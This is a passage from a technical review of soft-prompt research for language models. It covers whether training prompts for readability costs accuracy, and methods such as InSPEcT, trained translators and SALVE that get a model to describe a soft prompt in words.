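If the perplexity values are taken at face value, the projected soft prompts are about twice as unpredictable as natural text. If the values are logarithms, the prompts are 23 to 36 times as unpredictable. Either way, PEZ's real tokens have no consistent advantage, because their perplexity is lower than that of the projected soft prompts at 100 tokens but higher at 20 and five.

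Whether the penalty in the film-review experiment used the same scale also matters. For a string with a perplexity of 254,000, a weight of 0.01 gives a penalty of 2,540 on the ordinary scale but only 0.12 on the logarithmic one. Patel and colleagues describe the task reward as accuracy in one place and as a cross-entropy loss in another, so it is hard to tell how strong the penalty was relative to that reward.

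### Is the trade-off fundamental?

The fall in accuracy on SST-2 is probably real. Deng and colleagues tested their prompts on about 1,800 reviews, so the random choice of reviews would shift an accuracy near 80% by only about one point either way. The 10-point drop at one prompt length is much larger than that, and the nine-point drop at the other makes an accident less likely.

Luck in training is harder to rule out, because Patel and colleagues give one accuracy for each setting, with no error bars. Deng and colleagues ran RLPrompt 15 times for each result, with three random starts on each of five training samples. They considered this necessary because each sample had only 32 reviews. The standard deviation for their five-token prompts on SST-2 was only 0.8 points, but they used a much larger model, and results for DistilGPT2 may vary more.

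Also, only one setting on SST-2 combines the task with the penalty. A weight of 0.001 might have lowered accuracy very little, or nearly as much as 0.01 did. Without results for more weights, we can't tell how quickly accuracy falls as perplexity improves.

The word "fundamental" suggests the stronger claim that readable prompts cannot match unreadable ones however well we search. Supporting that claim would require comparing the best readable prompt with the best unreadable one, but the experiment compares only the prompts that one search found. Even without the penalty, the search did slightly worse with 15 tokens than with five, so it may well have missed better prompts.

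Repetition, rather than readability, may have caused some of the lost accuracy. Deng and colleagues found that writing "Absolutely" twice instead of once cut GPT-2 Large's accuracy on SST-2 by more than 15 points, to 72.3%, but cut RoBERTa's by only 2.5 points. If DistilGPT2 is as sensitive to repetition as GPT-2 Large, a penalty that encourages repetition will lower accuracy without making prompts clearer.

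A weaker penalty on a larger model barely reduced accuracy. Wen and colleagues added a small fluency term to PEZ with GPT-2 Large, and accuracy on SST-2 was 88.05% with the term and 88.12% without it, a difference well within the margin of error.

Model size also matters. DistilGPT2 was never trained to follow instructions, so a clear English sentence has little advantage over a string of odd words. When Deng and colleagues tested prompts for the Yelp task on GPT-2 models of different sizes, hand-written prompts did worse than all the trained ones on the smallest models. On the larger models, hand-written prompts generally did better than the trained ones, most of which came from a different model. The loss in task performance that Patel and colleagues measured when they added readability may therefore occur mainly in small models.

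### Two explanations for the unreadable prompts

Patel and colleagues suggest two reasons their prompts stayed hard to understand. Perplexity may be a poor proxy for scrutability, or soft prompts may have no meaningful interpretation as prompts.

Their results directly support the first explanation, because "Options Info Info Info" scored well on perplexity and is plainly not readable. They provide much less evidence about the second, because all the prompts trained with the penalty consisted of real tokens, and no soft prompt was ever trained to be readable. The second explanation is also too strong as a general rule, since four trained vectors can have nearly the same effect as "Be concise". It could still be true of prompts trained on thousands of labelled examples.

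Training with a better measure of readability would help separate the two explanations. If the resulting prompts were clear and described the task, perplexity was the problem. If they were clear but described something else, the second explanation would become more plausible, although a weak search or a weak model could have the same result.

Patel and colleagues suggest two replacements, BLEU and MAUVE, but neither seems suitable. BLEU counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human-written reference, but nobody has a reference for the prompts most worth reading. MAUVE compares two large collections of texts, so it can't score a single five-word prompt.

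Ratings from a language model look more promising. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* used a Llama model to rate the coherence of short texts and compared its ratings with those of people who didn't know how the texts were produced. The correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the texts. A search could also exploit these ratings, but not by repeating "Info".

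If the second explanation is right, no measure of readability will help, and Patel and colleagues propose studying the training data instead. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affected the result of training. Researchers could use them to find the examples that most shaped a soft prompt, then give the model those examples as an ordinary text prompt. If these examples worked better than the least influential ones, people could learn something about the soft prompt by reading them, without turning its vectors into words.

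## Does training for readability always cost accuracy?

Some researchers have trained prompts for readability and lost little accuracy, or even gained some. Patel and colleagues, however, reported a trade-off between the two, and their result has begun to be cited as a general finding. Kongsomjit and colleagues, for example, write that a number of methods for making soft prompts interpretable have found this trade-off, but the only work they cite for this is that of Patel and colleagues, whose penalised prompts all consisted of real tokens.

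### What a constraint must cost

Part of the claim is true by definition. Let $S$ be the set of all prompts of a given length, and $R$ the readable ones among them. Every prompt in $R$ is also in $S$, so

$$\min_{P\in R}\ell(P)\ \ge\ \min_{P\in S}\ell(P).$$

The best readable prompt can tie with the best prompt overall, but it can't have a lower training loss.

The same holds for a penalty $\lambda C(P)$, where $C$ measures how unreadable a prompt is. Take two weights $\lambda_1<\lambda_2$, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the prompts that minimise the loss plus the penalty under each. Since each prompt is the best one under its own weight,

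$$\ell(P_1)+\lambda_1C(P_1)\le \ell(P_2)+\lambda_1C(P_2),\qquad \ell(P_2)+\lambda_2C(P_2)\le \ell(P_1)+\lambda_2C(P_1).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_2-\lambda_1)\,(C(P_2)-C(P_1))\le 0$, so $P_2$ is at least as readable as $P_1$. The first inequality then gives $\ell(P_1)\le\ell(P_2)$, so a heavier penalty never lowers the training loss of the best prompt.

This argument doesn't show how much worse the best readable prompt performs. If the best unreadable prompt has a loss of 0.30 and the best readable one 0.31, the difference would be too small to notice. On a model that ignores instructions, the best readable prompt might have a loss of 0.60, and the same inequality would hold.

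It also doesn't cover unseen data. Suppose a search can choose among 10,000 unreadable prompts, each of which would classify 80% of all film reviews correctly, with independent errors. The chance that a given prompt gets all of 32 training reviews right is $0.8^{32}$, or about 0.0008, so about eight of the 10,000 will do so by luck. Among 100 readable prompts of the same quality, the chance that at least one will is only about 8%. Judged by the training reviews, readability then seems to reduce accuracy, but both kinds of prompt classify 80% of new reviews correctly.

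Finally, a weak search can distort the measured cost in either direction. Write $\ell^*$ for the lowest loss of any prompt and $\ell^*_R$ for the lowest loss of any readable one. Let $e$ and $e_R$ be the amounts by which the two searches miss these values. Then

$$\text{measured cost}=(\ell^*_R-\ell^*)+e_R-e .$$

Suppose the lowest possible loss is 0.20 for any prompt and 0.25 for a readable one, so requiring readability raises the lowest loss by 0.05. If the unrestricted search reaches 0.20 but the readable search stops early at 0.50, the measured increase is 0.30, of which 0.25 comes from stopping early. If the readable search reaches 0.25 but the unrestricted one gets stuck at 0.40, readability seems to lower the loss by 0.15. Whenever adding a readability term improves the training loss, the unrestricted search must have failed to find the best prompt.

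### Fluent fragments for GPT-2

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) report such an improvement, though in accuracy, in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*. Their method, FluentPrompt, moves each prompt vector in the direction that lowers the loss, adds random noise, and replaces the result with the embedding of the nearest token. The noise shrinks during training, so the search explores widely at first and settles down later. It minimises

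$$-(1-\lambda)\log p_\theta(y\mid P,x)-\lambda\log p_\theta(P),$$

where the second term is low when the model finds the prompt itself probable. They trained ten-token prompts for GPT-2 Large on film reviews, Amazon product reviews and news topics. They report the average logarithm of perplexity, which the table converts to ordinary perplexity.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the fluency term | Accuracy with it | Perplexity without it | Perplexity with it |
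|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 87.6% | 88.9% | 940,000 | 19,000 |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 86.4% | 1,700,000 | 34,000 |
| AG News | 74.6% | 76.4% | 3,400,000 | 25,000 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the fluency term was added. But both searches cover the same strings, so the search without the term could have found the same prompts. On Amazon that search evidently went wrong, since the model scored 75.8% with no trained prompt. The fluency term probably helped by steering the search away from poor prompts. The weight in the table, 0.003, was the smallest of the five that Shi and colleagues tried and gave the best results, which fits the expectation that heavier penalties reduce accuracy more.

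A perplexity of 19,000 is still very high, but some individual prompts were much more fluent. The five-token fragment *Kubrick, "The Shining* reached 87.5% on SST-2 with a perplexity of 13, nearly matching the 87.6% of an unreadable string with a perplexity above a million. On Amazon, a prompt made up of "scathing", punctuation and line breaks scored 83.1%, slightly above the 82.2% of an unreadable string.

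Shi and colleagues judged readability by perplexity and by looking at examples, without asking other readers. Perplexity can mislead even when the text has no repetition. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a very simple passage had one of the lowest perplexities, and a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

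None of the FluentPrompt prompts stated the task. Shi and colleagues found that the effective ones were related to the topic and made the model's answers more balanced across labels. GPT-2 tends to favor some labels whatever the input, and a word such as "disappointing" may offset a bias toward "positive". To measure balance, they gave the model a neutral sentence, such as "This is a movie review", and calculated how evenly it spread probability across the labels. The rank correlation between balance and accuracy was 0.61 on SST-2, 0.75 on Amazon and 0.43 on AG News.

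They then tuned prompts for balance and topic alone, without labels. These prompts scored 88.2% on SST-2 and 85.3% on Amazon, almost as high as those trained with labels, but only 68.0% on AG News. This may be why making prompts fluent reduced accuracy so little on sentiment tasks. The prompt mainly had to correct a bias in the model, which a fragment about Kubrick can do as well as gibberish. But a reader could not tell from such a fragment what the prompt does.

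### Keeping unlikely tokens out of the search

The odd words in RLPrompt's prompts may also come from a weakness in the search, as Choi, Bae and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hard Prompts Made Interpretable*. At each position in the prompt, RLPrompt's network estimates the value of every token in the vocabulary. Choi and colleagues' setup has 50,272 tokens, but the network outputs only 768 numbers and gets each estimate by taking their dot product with that token's vector. It therefore can't set the 50,272 estimates independently.

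Suppose a vocabulary has "good" at $(1,0)$, "film" at $(0,1)$ and "widget" at $(1,1)$. If the network outputs $(a,b)$, "good" gets the value $a$, "film" gets $b$ and "widget" gets $a+b$. If the true values are 50 for "good", 50 for "film" and 0 for "widget", a network that values the first two correctly will value "widget" at 100. Training concentrates on the tokens that the network already chooses often, so the large errors occur on unlikely tokens, and the search keeps trying them.

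Choi and colleagues' method, PIN, makes two changes to RLPrompt. At each position, it chooses from only the 10,000 tokens that a small language model ranks as most likely, which excludes about 80% of the vocabulary. To encourage exploration, RLPrompt's training objective uses ordinary entropy, which leaves every token some chance of selection. PIN replaces this with sparse Tsallis entropy, which reduces the chance to exactly zero for tokens with low estimated value.

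With RoBERTa-large and 16 training examples per label, average accuracy on seven datasets rose from 81.6% with RLPrompt to 82.8% with PIN. Accuracy rose most on AG News, from 77.5% to 82.6%, and fell only on a set of customer reviews, from 89.5% to 88.3%.

In experiments on finding captions for images, PIN worked best when its filter kept 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. With fewer, it lost useful words, and with more, the errors in the estimated values returned. The formula for measured cost would predict this pattern.

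The evidence on readability is thinner. For film reviews, PIN produced "This language delivery feels consistently", which leads naturally into a verdict, while RLPrompt produced "o overall downright just downright". But PIN's prompt for Yelp reviews was "Overall absolutely utter complete absolutely". Choi and colleagues had GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, rate the image captions for interpretability from 1 to 5. Across three datasets, PIN averaged between 2.3 and 3.6, PEZ averaged between 1.7 and 2.1, and RLPrompt always scored 1. They collected no ratings for the classification prompts.

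### Letting a language model write the candidates

In *iPrompt*, Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022) get readable prompts by having a language model write them. They give GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model, a few examples from a dataset and have it suggest prompts. A program scores each prompt by how probable it makes the correct answers, keeps the best few, cuts each one off at a random point and has GPT-J write new endings. For example, "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments". The score does not reward fluency, but the prompts are fluent because GPT-J wrote them.

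On four sentiment datasets, iPrompt's prompts beat AutoPrompt's by 1 to 12 percentage points with GPT-J. On SST-2, iPrompt's scored 86.7% and AutoPrompt's 76.7%. The gap was wider when Singh and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-3. AutoPrompt's averaged 61.8% on SST-2, barely above the 58.4% with no prompt, while iPrompt's averaged 82.4%.

Singh and colleagues also had four doctoral students rate how interpretable and accurate the prompts were for arithmetic and language tasks with known descriptions. With ratings rescaled to a maximum of 100, iPrompt's average ranged from 42 to 60 across three collections of tasks, and AutoPrompt's from 21 to 25.

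These results show that readable prompts can beat unreadable ones, but they don't isolate how readability itself affects accuracy, because iPrompt and AutoPrompt also search in completely different ways. Singh and colleagues report no version of iPrompt that searches the same way without fluent candidates.

They do offer a reason to expect readable prompts to lose less accuracy as models improve. They tested several models on pairs of numbers, with instructions such as "Return the sum of the inputs", some right for the task and some wrong. Small models did badly whatever the instruction, while GPT-J and GPT-3 were accurate only with the right one. Restricting a search to readable text should therefore reduce accuracy less on models like these two.

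*BayesPrompt* comes closer to separating the goal from the search. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) take an answer $a$ and look for a question $q$ that would lead a small Llama model to give it, by minimising

$$-\log P(a\mid q)-\log P(q).$$

The second term favours fluent questions. They first minimised the objective with greedy coordinate gradient, a search that shortlists tokens by gradient much as AutoPrompt does. Across 371 answers, the resulting questions made each answer about as probable as the real question did, but were noticeably less fluent.

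Their own method uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. It starts with a question written by a model they trained to generate questions from answers, then repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete words. It always accepts a change that improves the combined probability of question and answer, after correcting for how often it would propose the change and its reverse. It sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so it can escape a local optimum. The method produced the most fluent questions of all the methods, and they made the answer only slightly less probable than the real question did.

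So the same readability term gave unreadable prompts with one search and fluent ones with another. The search method can't explain the whole difference, because the gradient searches in this comparison began from random tokens, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that a better starting point greatly improves those searches too. They also write that no earlier method had achieved both fluency and high confidence in the answer, but they overlook how well iPrompt's fluent prompts did on sentiment.

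Readability and performance can also go together when researchers search for text that strongly activates one internal feature of a language model. *ADAPT* (2026) describes a fluency penalty as a way to keep such a search from getting stuck at poor solutions, and applies heavier penalties only in later rounds. Even without a penalty, prompts that activated their target feature more strongly tended to be more interpretable to three raters, with a correlation of 0.645.

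### Prompts for models that link images and text

Work on image models shows most clearly how a constraint can help on unseen data. OpenAI's CLIP model turns pictures and phrases into vectors in a shared space and labels a picture with the phrase whose vector points in the most similar direction. Replacing the words "a photo of a" in front of a class name with trained vectors improves accuracy on the classes used in training, but often reduces it on other classes.

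In *LASP*, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2022) add a second loss that compares trained prompts with 34 hand-written phrases. CLIP's text encoder turns both into vectors, and training rewards a prompt for "dog" when its vector is closer to the hand-written phrases about dogs than to those about other classes. They trained four vectors with 16 images per class and averaged the results over 11 datasets:

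| Prompt | Classes used in training | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| Trained on images only | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| Trained with the added text loss | 81.3% | 71.5% |

The text loss cost 1.4 points on the training classes and gained 8.3 on new ones. (The full version of LASP did better on both, but it also adjusts part of the image encoder, so it is no longer pure prompt training.)

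However, this doesn't show that readable prompts generalise better, because Bulat and Tzimiropoulos did not measure readability. Patel and colleagues say the method makes a soft prompt's nearest tokens resemble hand-written text, but the added loss acts on the text encoder's output, not on the prompt vectors. Khashabi and colleagues' results suggest that the nearest tokens could still be anything.

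Most of the benefit of the text loss came from tying the prompt to the class names rather than from the meaning of the surrounding words. When Bulat and Tzimiropoulos replaced the 34 phrases with grammatical but incoherent sentences that ended in the class name, accuracy on new classes fell from 52.1% to 51.6% on a texture dataset and from 71.8% to 68.6% on a human action dataset. Without the text loss, it was 41.2% and 56.1%.

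More recent work on image models has used other ideas of readability. *Exploring Interpretability for Visual Prompt Tuning with Cross-layer Concepts* (2025) links trained prompts to visual concepts that people can recognise. Users interpret a prompt by looking at what it corresponds to in a picture, so this approach does not test whether the prompt could be a sentence.

*What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) expresses CLIP's text vector for each class as a weighted mixture of 10,000 common words, before and after ordinary prompt training. On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten after training. For satellite pictures of annual crop land, "farmland" and "crops" fell out of the top 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten.

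The words changed more on datasets where training improved accuracy more. The satellite pictures had both the largest gain, 60.3 percentage points, and the largest change in words. This might mean that a readability constraint would sacrifice the most accuracy on the datasets where training helps most, but Kamiya and colleagues did not train any prompts under such a constraint. They warn that similar words can replace one another in the mixture without changing the vector much, and that a close match needs about 450 words. Some of the apparent loss of meaning may therefore come from the method of analysis.

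### Does somebody need to have a good prompt already?

Patel and colleagues object that both iPrompt and the method of Bulat and Tzimiropoulos require manually written prompts. They most want to use trained prompts when people don't know how to get the behaviour they want, and a method that starts from a good prompt doesn't help in those cases.

The objection applies to Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, although their good results with incoherent sentences suggest class names may be enough. It doesn't apply to iPrompt, whose candidates come from GPT-J and the data, while a person writes only a generic lead-in such as "To compute the output from the input". FluentPrompt and PIN don't start from a good prompt either.

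Singh and colleagues also tried iPrompt on problems where a good prompt is less obvious. They gave a scientific language model the names of chemical compounds, labelled by whether they were toxic to a particular biological target, without mentioning toxicity. The top prompt mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs, while none of the prompts did when the model got no data. Distinguishing two groups of proteins from their raw sequences was harder. A relevant keyword appeared among the top 20 prompts in 83% of runs for one pair of groups but 33% for another, compared with 23% without data.

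Requiring a readable prompt may still reduce accuracy on some tasks. iPrompt can find only descriptions that the model can write and use. Its success at recovering a known description depended on whether the model could do the task when given that description. If a task depends on a pattern that the model cannot describe, a search through the model's own suggestions will miss it, but a soft prompt might capture it. *BayesPrompt* has a similar limit, because the model that writes its starting questions learned from human-written questions and answers.

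### When the cost was large, small or absent

| Work | Where readability came from | Human-written prompts needed | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | Perplexity penalty in RLPrompt | No | −10 and −9 |
| Wen and colleagues | Light fluency term in PEZ | No | −0.1 |
| Shi and colleagues | Light fluency term in a noisy gradient search | No | +1 to +11 |
| Choi and colleagues | Filter for likely tokens and sparse choice | No | −1 to +5 |
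| Singh and colleagues | Candidates written by GPT-J | No | +1 to +12, against AutoPrompt |
| Bulat and Tzimiropoulos | Closeness to hand-written phrases | Yes | −1.4 on training classes, +8.3 on new ones |

The large drop in accuracy occurred with a very small model and a penalty that encouraged repetition. Light penalties barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy rose where the readability constraint also improved a poor search or reduced overfitting. These gains therefore reflect weaknesses in the unrestricted methods and don't show that readable prompts match the best unreadable ones.

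Wen and colleagues' soft prompts for GPT-2 Large scored about 4.5 points higher than FluentPrompt on SST-2 and 16 points higher on AG News. The setups differ, but real-token prompts trained without a fluency term scored about the same as FluentPrompt's or lower. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from requiring real tokens, and little from requiring them to be fluent.

The gap depends on the amount of data and the task. Like RLPrompt, PIN beat soft prompts with only 16 examples per label. Its average lead was about seven points. But on a dataset with ten topics, soft prompts scored 59.7% and PIN scored 49.5%. Choi and colleagues suggest that PIN did worse there because its reward does not directly indicate which label was correct, whereas a soft prompt's gradient does.

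The loss in accuracy also depends on what we require of a readable prompt. A fragment about Kubrick lowered accuracy by 0.1 points, but it is not an instruction. Full hand-written instructions averaged 66.6% with RoBERTa in Choi and colleagues' comparison, 16 points below PIN. But for GPT-J on arithmetic, the correct plain instruction scored highest at 54.0%, compared with 51.5% for iPrompt's prompts and 41.6% for AutoPrompt's unreadable ones.

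## Can a language model put a soft prompt into words?

A language model responds to a soft prompt's vectors even when their nearest tokens are meaningless, so several groups have tried to get the model to describe the prompt. The main difficulty is telling whether the description comes from the prompt, because a model will usually produce a plausible task description when asked for one.

### Copying a prompt into a second run

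Ramati and colleagues call their method InSPEcT, short for "Inspecting Soft Prompts by Eliciting Task descriptions". It uses hidden representations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer for every position in its input. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on a soft prompt of $n$ vectors and save their hidden representations at one layer, $\ell$.
2. Write a second input that describes a few other tasks and lists their labels, such as identifying the emotion in a text as joy, sadness, anger or fear. End it with $n$ placeholders, each an "x".
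3. Run the model on the second input. At a chosen layer $\ell^*$, replace the placeholders' representations with the saved ones, so that $x_i^{\ell^*}\leftarrow p_i^{\ell}$ for every position $i$.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the model treats the copied representations as one more task description, it should follow the pattern and write a description with labels. For a prompt trained on film reviews, the model produced "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

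Ramati and colleagues tested InSPEcT on three Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each task, they trained 12 soft prompts of 7 to 56 vectors and saved copies during training. The best descriptions named every label and had word-overlap scores of 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1. Descriptions generally improved as the prompts became more accurate, and longer prompts produced better descriptions. On the 8-billion-parameter model, description quality dipped slightly for the most accurate prompts, probably because some of them had only seven vectors.

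Word-overlap scores overstate how accurate the descriptions are. Four graduate students rated the accuracy of 218 descriptions from 1 to 4, and their ratings correlated with the overlap scores at 0.66. But of the 36 descriptions with the highest overlap, only four got the top rating, and 18 got a 2.

The example tasks in the second input could also have influenced the descriptions, so Ramati and colleagues removed everything from that input except the placeholders. A film-review prompt still produced text about a reviewer who liked a movie, and a news prompt produced a list that included world, business, technology and sports. No example could have suggested those words. But the news list also included fashion, travel and gaming, which are not AG News labels.

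A bigger problem is the choice of layers. Kongsomjit and colleagues found no recommended pair of layers in the InSPEcT paper or its code, so they tried all 1,024 combinations for Llama 3.1 8B, most of which produced nonsense. They kept the pair whose output best matched the known labels or task description. The search took about 25 minutes of computing per task.

Choosing the best of 1,024 outputs makes lucky matches likely. If each output had a 0.5% chance of naming both "positive" and "negative" by accident, the chance of at least one such match would be about 99%, assuming the outputs are independent. Luck would not explain why descriptions improve as a prompt is trained, so that trend is better evidence than any single description.

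The method is hardest to use on unfamiliar prompts, where it would be most useful, because the person inspecting them has no labels to search with. That person could choose the layers on familiar tasks and reuse them, but when Kongsomjit and colleagues tried this on a large set of artificial tasks, the descriptions named none of the right labels. However, they were testing InSPEcT against their own method, and their soft prompts differed from those in the original study.

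### Finding shortcuts in the training data

Ramati and colleagues also used InSPEcT to look for shortcuts. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Certain words are more common with one answer than with the others, so a model can do fairly well without comparing the sentences.

They trained ten prompts of 14 vectors each on SNLI and saved copies of them over eight passes through the data. They then changed InSPEcT's second input to ask which features the model used for each label, and counted the words in the output that earlier research had linked to shortcuts. These words became more common early in training, while two comparison groups of words became slightly rarer.

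The next test was whether prompts were more biased when their descriptions contained a shortcut word. If "entailment" is the right answer for 65% of the examples containing "outside" but the model gives that answer for 70% of them, the bias is five percentage points. Bias was generally positive when the description contained the shortcut word and centred on zero when it did not.

This is the best evidence that a verbalisation can reveal something about how a soft prompt works, not just which task it performs. The reported p-value is about 3 in 100 billion, but this probably overstates the certainty, because many of the comparisons came from the same ten prompts. The researchers also knew which words to look for, while a reader who didn't would have to pick them out from everything else the model wrote.

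An omission in a description can also be informative, but it is harder to interpret. For SST-5, which has five labels from "terrible" to "great", the descriptions often named only "good", "bad" and "neutral". Ramati and colleagues suggest that the soft prompts may not have captured the full range, since the model often confused "terrible" with "bad" and "great" with "good". But the model answered "terrible" for 43% of the terrible reviews, so a description without that label was incomplete.

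### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues avoid the choice of layers by training a model to do the translation. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors on each of many datasets, all for Llama 3.1 8B, and paired each prompt with a text about its task. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model to produce the text from the vectors. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{t}\log p_\phi(w_t\mid P,w_{<t}),$$

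where $P$ is the soft prompt, $w_t$ is the $t$-th token of the text and $\phi$ stands for the translator's weights. The finished translator takes an unfamiliar soft prompt and writes a description of it.

They built two translators. The first was trained only to list labels, using 5,500 artificial classification datasets, each with five closely related labels, such as music, films, books, art and software. On datasets held back from training, it named 80% of the labels, with an F1 score of 0.68. For a prompt that sorted kinds of medicine, it got four of the five labels right, missed "antipyretic" and added "antiseptic".

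The second translator was trained on a more varied set of 539 tasks with written instructions. Another language model paraphrased each instruction ten times to provide more training text. On 96 held-out tasks, the translations had a word-overlap score of 0.24 with the real instructions, compared with 0.14 for InSPEcT. Some translations were nearly right. For a task that involved filling a blank with one of two options, the translation was an instruction to pick the correct option and answer "A" or "B".

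### Do more accurate prompts give better descriptions?

Ramati and colleagues found that descriptions improved as soft prompts became more accurate, but Kongsomjit and colleagues dispute the link. One of their prompts, for distinguishing pity, empathy, compassion, mercy and sorrow, was only 41% accurate, but its translation named all five labels. Another, for sensing technologies, was 93% accurate, but its translation left out "lidar" and "radar" and included "google". They suggest that an inaccurate prompt may contain the right instructions, which a small model fails to carry out.

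These findings may not conflict, because Ramati and colleagues followed prompts for the same task as training improved them, whereas Kongsomjit and colleagues compared prompts for different tasks, some much harder than others. With five labels, 41% is about twice chance, and pity and compassion are so similar that even a very good prompt might not do much better.

The translator may also be adding labels that did not come from the prompt. It was trained on thousands of lists of related words, so if it decodes "compassion" from the vectors, it may well output "mercy" and "pity" too. Kongsomjit and colleagues give examples of good translations from weak prompts but do not give a correlation between accuracy and quality. Running the translator on copies of one soft prompt saved at different stages of training would be a more direct test.

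### What does "32% retained" mean?

Kongsomjit and colleagues used the translations as prompts to check that they were more than plausible text. They scored the model's answers by word overlap with the correct answers. The average score was 0.70 with the soft prompts and 0.22 with the translations, which the researchers describe as retaining about 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

That percentage treats zero as the starting point, but a prompt that contains no information about the task can also score above zero. Their generic prompt told the model only that it would get some input and should predict the output. If this scores $b$, the share of the soft prompts' improvement that the translations keep is

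$$\frac{0.22-b}{0.70-b}.$$

Kongsomjit and colleagues do not state the generic prompt's score, $b$, in the text, but they call InSPEcT the next closest method, at 13% of the soft prompts' score. The generic prompt therefore probably scored no more than about 0.09. The translations probably kept between about 21% of the improvement (if $b=0.09$) and 31% (if $b=0$).

Some of that improvement came from selection rather than from reading the vectors. For each task, the researchers sampled ten translations, tried them on the training examples and kept the one that worked best. Without this selection, the average score was 0.18, and the share with $b=0.09$ fell to 15%. But the real instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so even a perfect translation might not have done much better.

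The results on individual tasks are more encouraging. About 84% of the translations matched or beat the generic prompt, and 25% matched or beat the real instructions. For InSPEcT's descriptions, 47% matched or beat the generic prompt. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini with no loss of performance, while InSPEcT's descriptions did worse than the generic prompt there.

### Asking the model, then checking its answers

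Hu and colleagues also ask the model to state the soft prompt, but they use the training data to choose among its answers. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent VErbalization), first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors in the position of the system prompt, the instructions that normally come before a conversation. It then asks the same model to repeat its system prompt and supplies the opening of the reply.

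One such request is unreliable, because the model often gives a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant" or repeats the question. SALVE therefore builds the answer one sentence at a time:

1. Start with four empty texts.
2. With the soft prompt in place, sample 16 possible next sentences for each text, which gives 64 candidates.
3. Replace the soft prompt with each candidate text in turn and measure the loss on 256 training examples.
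4. Keep the four texts with the lowest loss and repeat, for 12 rounds in all.

The result is the text with the lowest loss from any round. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure a beam search.

For the main test, Hu and colleagues used number sequences written by a model that had been told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with 10,000 examples for each animal. They compared SALVE with several ways of searching for text directly, and ran each method five times per animal. GCG is the gradient-guided search also used in the *BayesPrompt* experiments. GBDA learns a probability for every token at each position in the prompt, then samples prompts from those probabilities. The versions marked "reg" add a penalty for text to which the model assigns low probability. OPRO uses GPT-5.4-mini to propose new prompts based on examples from the data and the scores of earlier prompts.

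| Prompt | Loss on the number sequences | Fluency (lower is better) | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real instruction | 0.410 | 2.80 | – |
| No instruction | 0.523 | – | – |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 5.29 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG | 0.470 | 11.70 | 0 of 20 |
| GCG-reg | 0.517 | 4.38 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 12.93 | 0 of 20 |
| GBDA-reg | 0.558 | 4.72 | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 2.46 | 18 of 20 |

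The fluency scores are logarithms of perplexity, so the penalty cut the perplexity of GCG's prompts from about 120,000 to about 80. But it also removed almost 90% of their improvement over no instruction. GBDA with the penalty did worse than no instruction at all. The penalised prompts weren't readable either. One was mostly the word "licenses" repeated dozens of times, which lowers perplexity in the same way as "Info Info Info".

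SALVE had both the lowest loss and the most fluent text. Like iPrompt, it needs no fluency penalty because a language model writes the candidates. When Hu and colleagues used SALVE's texts as system prompts, the model named the right animal as its favourite in 88% of answers, compared with 98% for the real instruction.

The sentence-by-sentence search contributed little to this result. Sampling many complete answers and keeping the best also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs, and LARGO, an earlier method that verbalises soft prompts, did so in 17. All the successful methods trained a soft prompt and asked the model to put it into words.

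This step matters less when the pattern is visible in the data. In another test, the hidden instruction was to use only numbers made of sixes and sevens. OPRO and SALVE each recovered the instruction in all five runs, and GCG's output mentioned the digits in four. In the animal test, readers could find no clue to the preference in the numbers, but the soft prompt had still picked it up through training.

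### Why this was a favourable case

An English instruction had produced the number sequences, so there was an English answer to find. Hu and colleagues prove that, on average, no system prompt can fit such data better than the instruction behind it. Let $s^\star$ be the real instruction and $s$ any other prompt. The expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\big)+\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^\star)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big).$$

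The first term is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answers under the real instruction, and it doesn't depend on $s$. The second term is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero when $s=s^\star$.

Suppose the real instruction makes the model continue a sequence with 7 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%. The expected loss under that instruction is $-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.673$. A prompt that reverses the percentages has an expected loss of about 0.754, and the difference of 0.081 is the KL divergence. No prompt, whether text or a list of vectors, can have an expected loss below 0.673.

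In this setting, the best prompt overall is also readable, so requiring readable text does not raise the lowest possible loss. This is not guaranteed for a soft prompt trained on film reviews, because people or events produced the labels, and the prompt that fits them best may have no equivalent in English. The proof also assumes unlimited data and unfiltered answers, which the experiments only approximate.

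Hu and colleagues tested a less favourable case, in which they gave the model its preference through activation steering instead of an instruction. They added a trained vector to the model's internal representations while it wrote the numbers. Across nine animals and three models, SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, at least one candidate text named the animal, but SALVE selected a different one, usually because it fitted the data better. In the other 50, no candidate named the animal.

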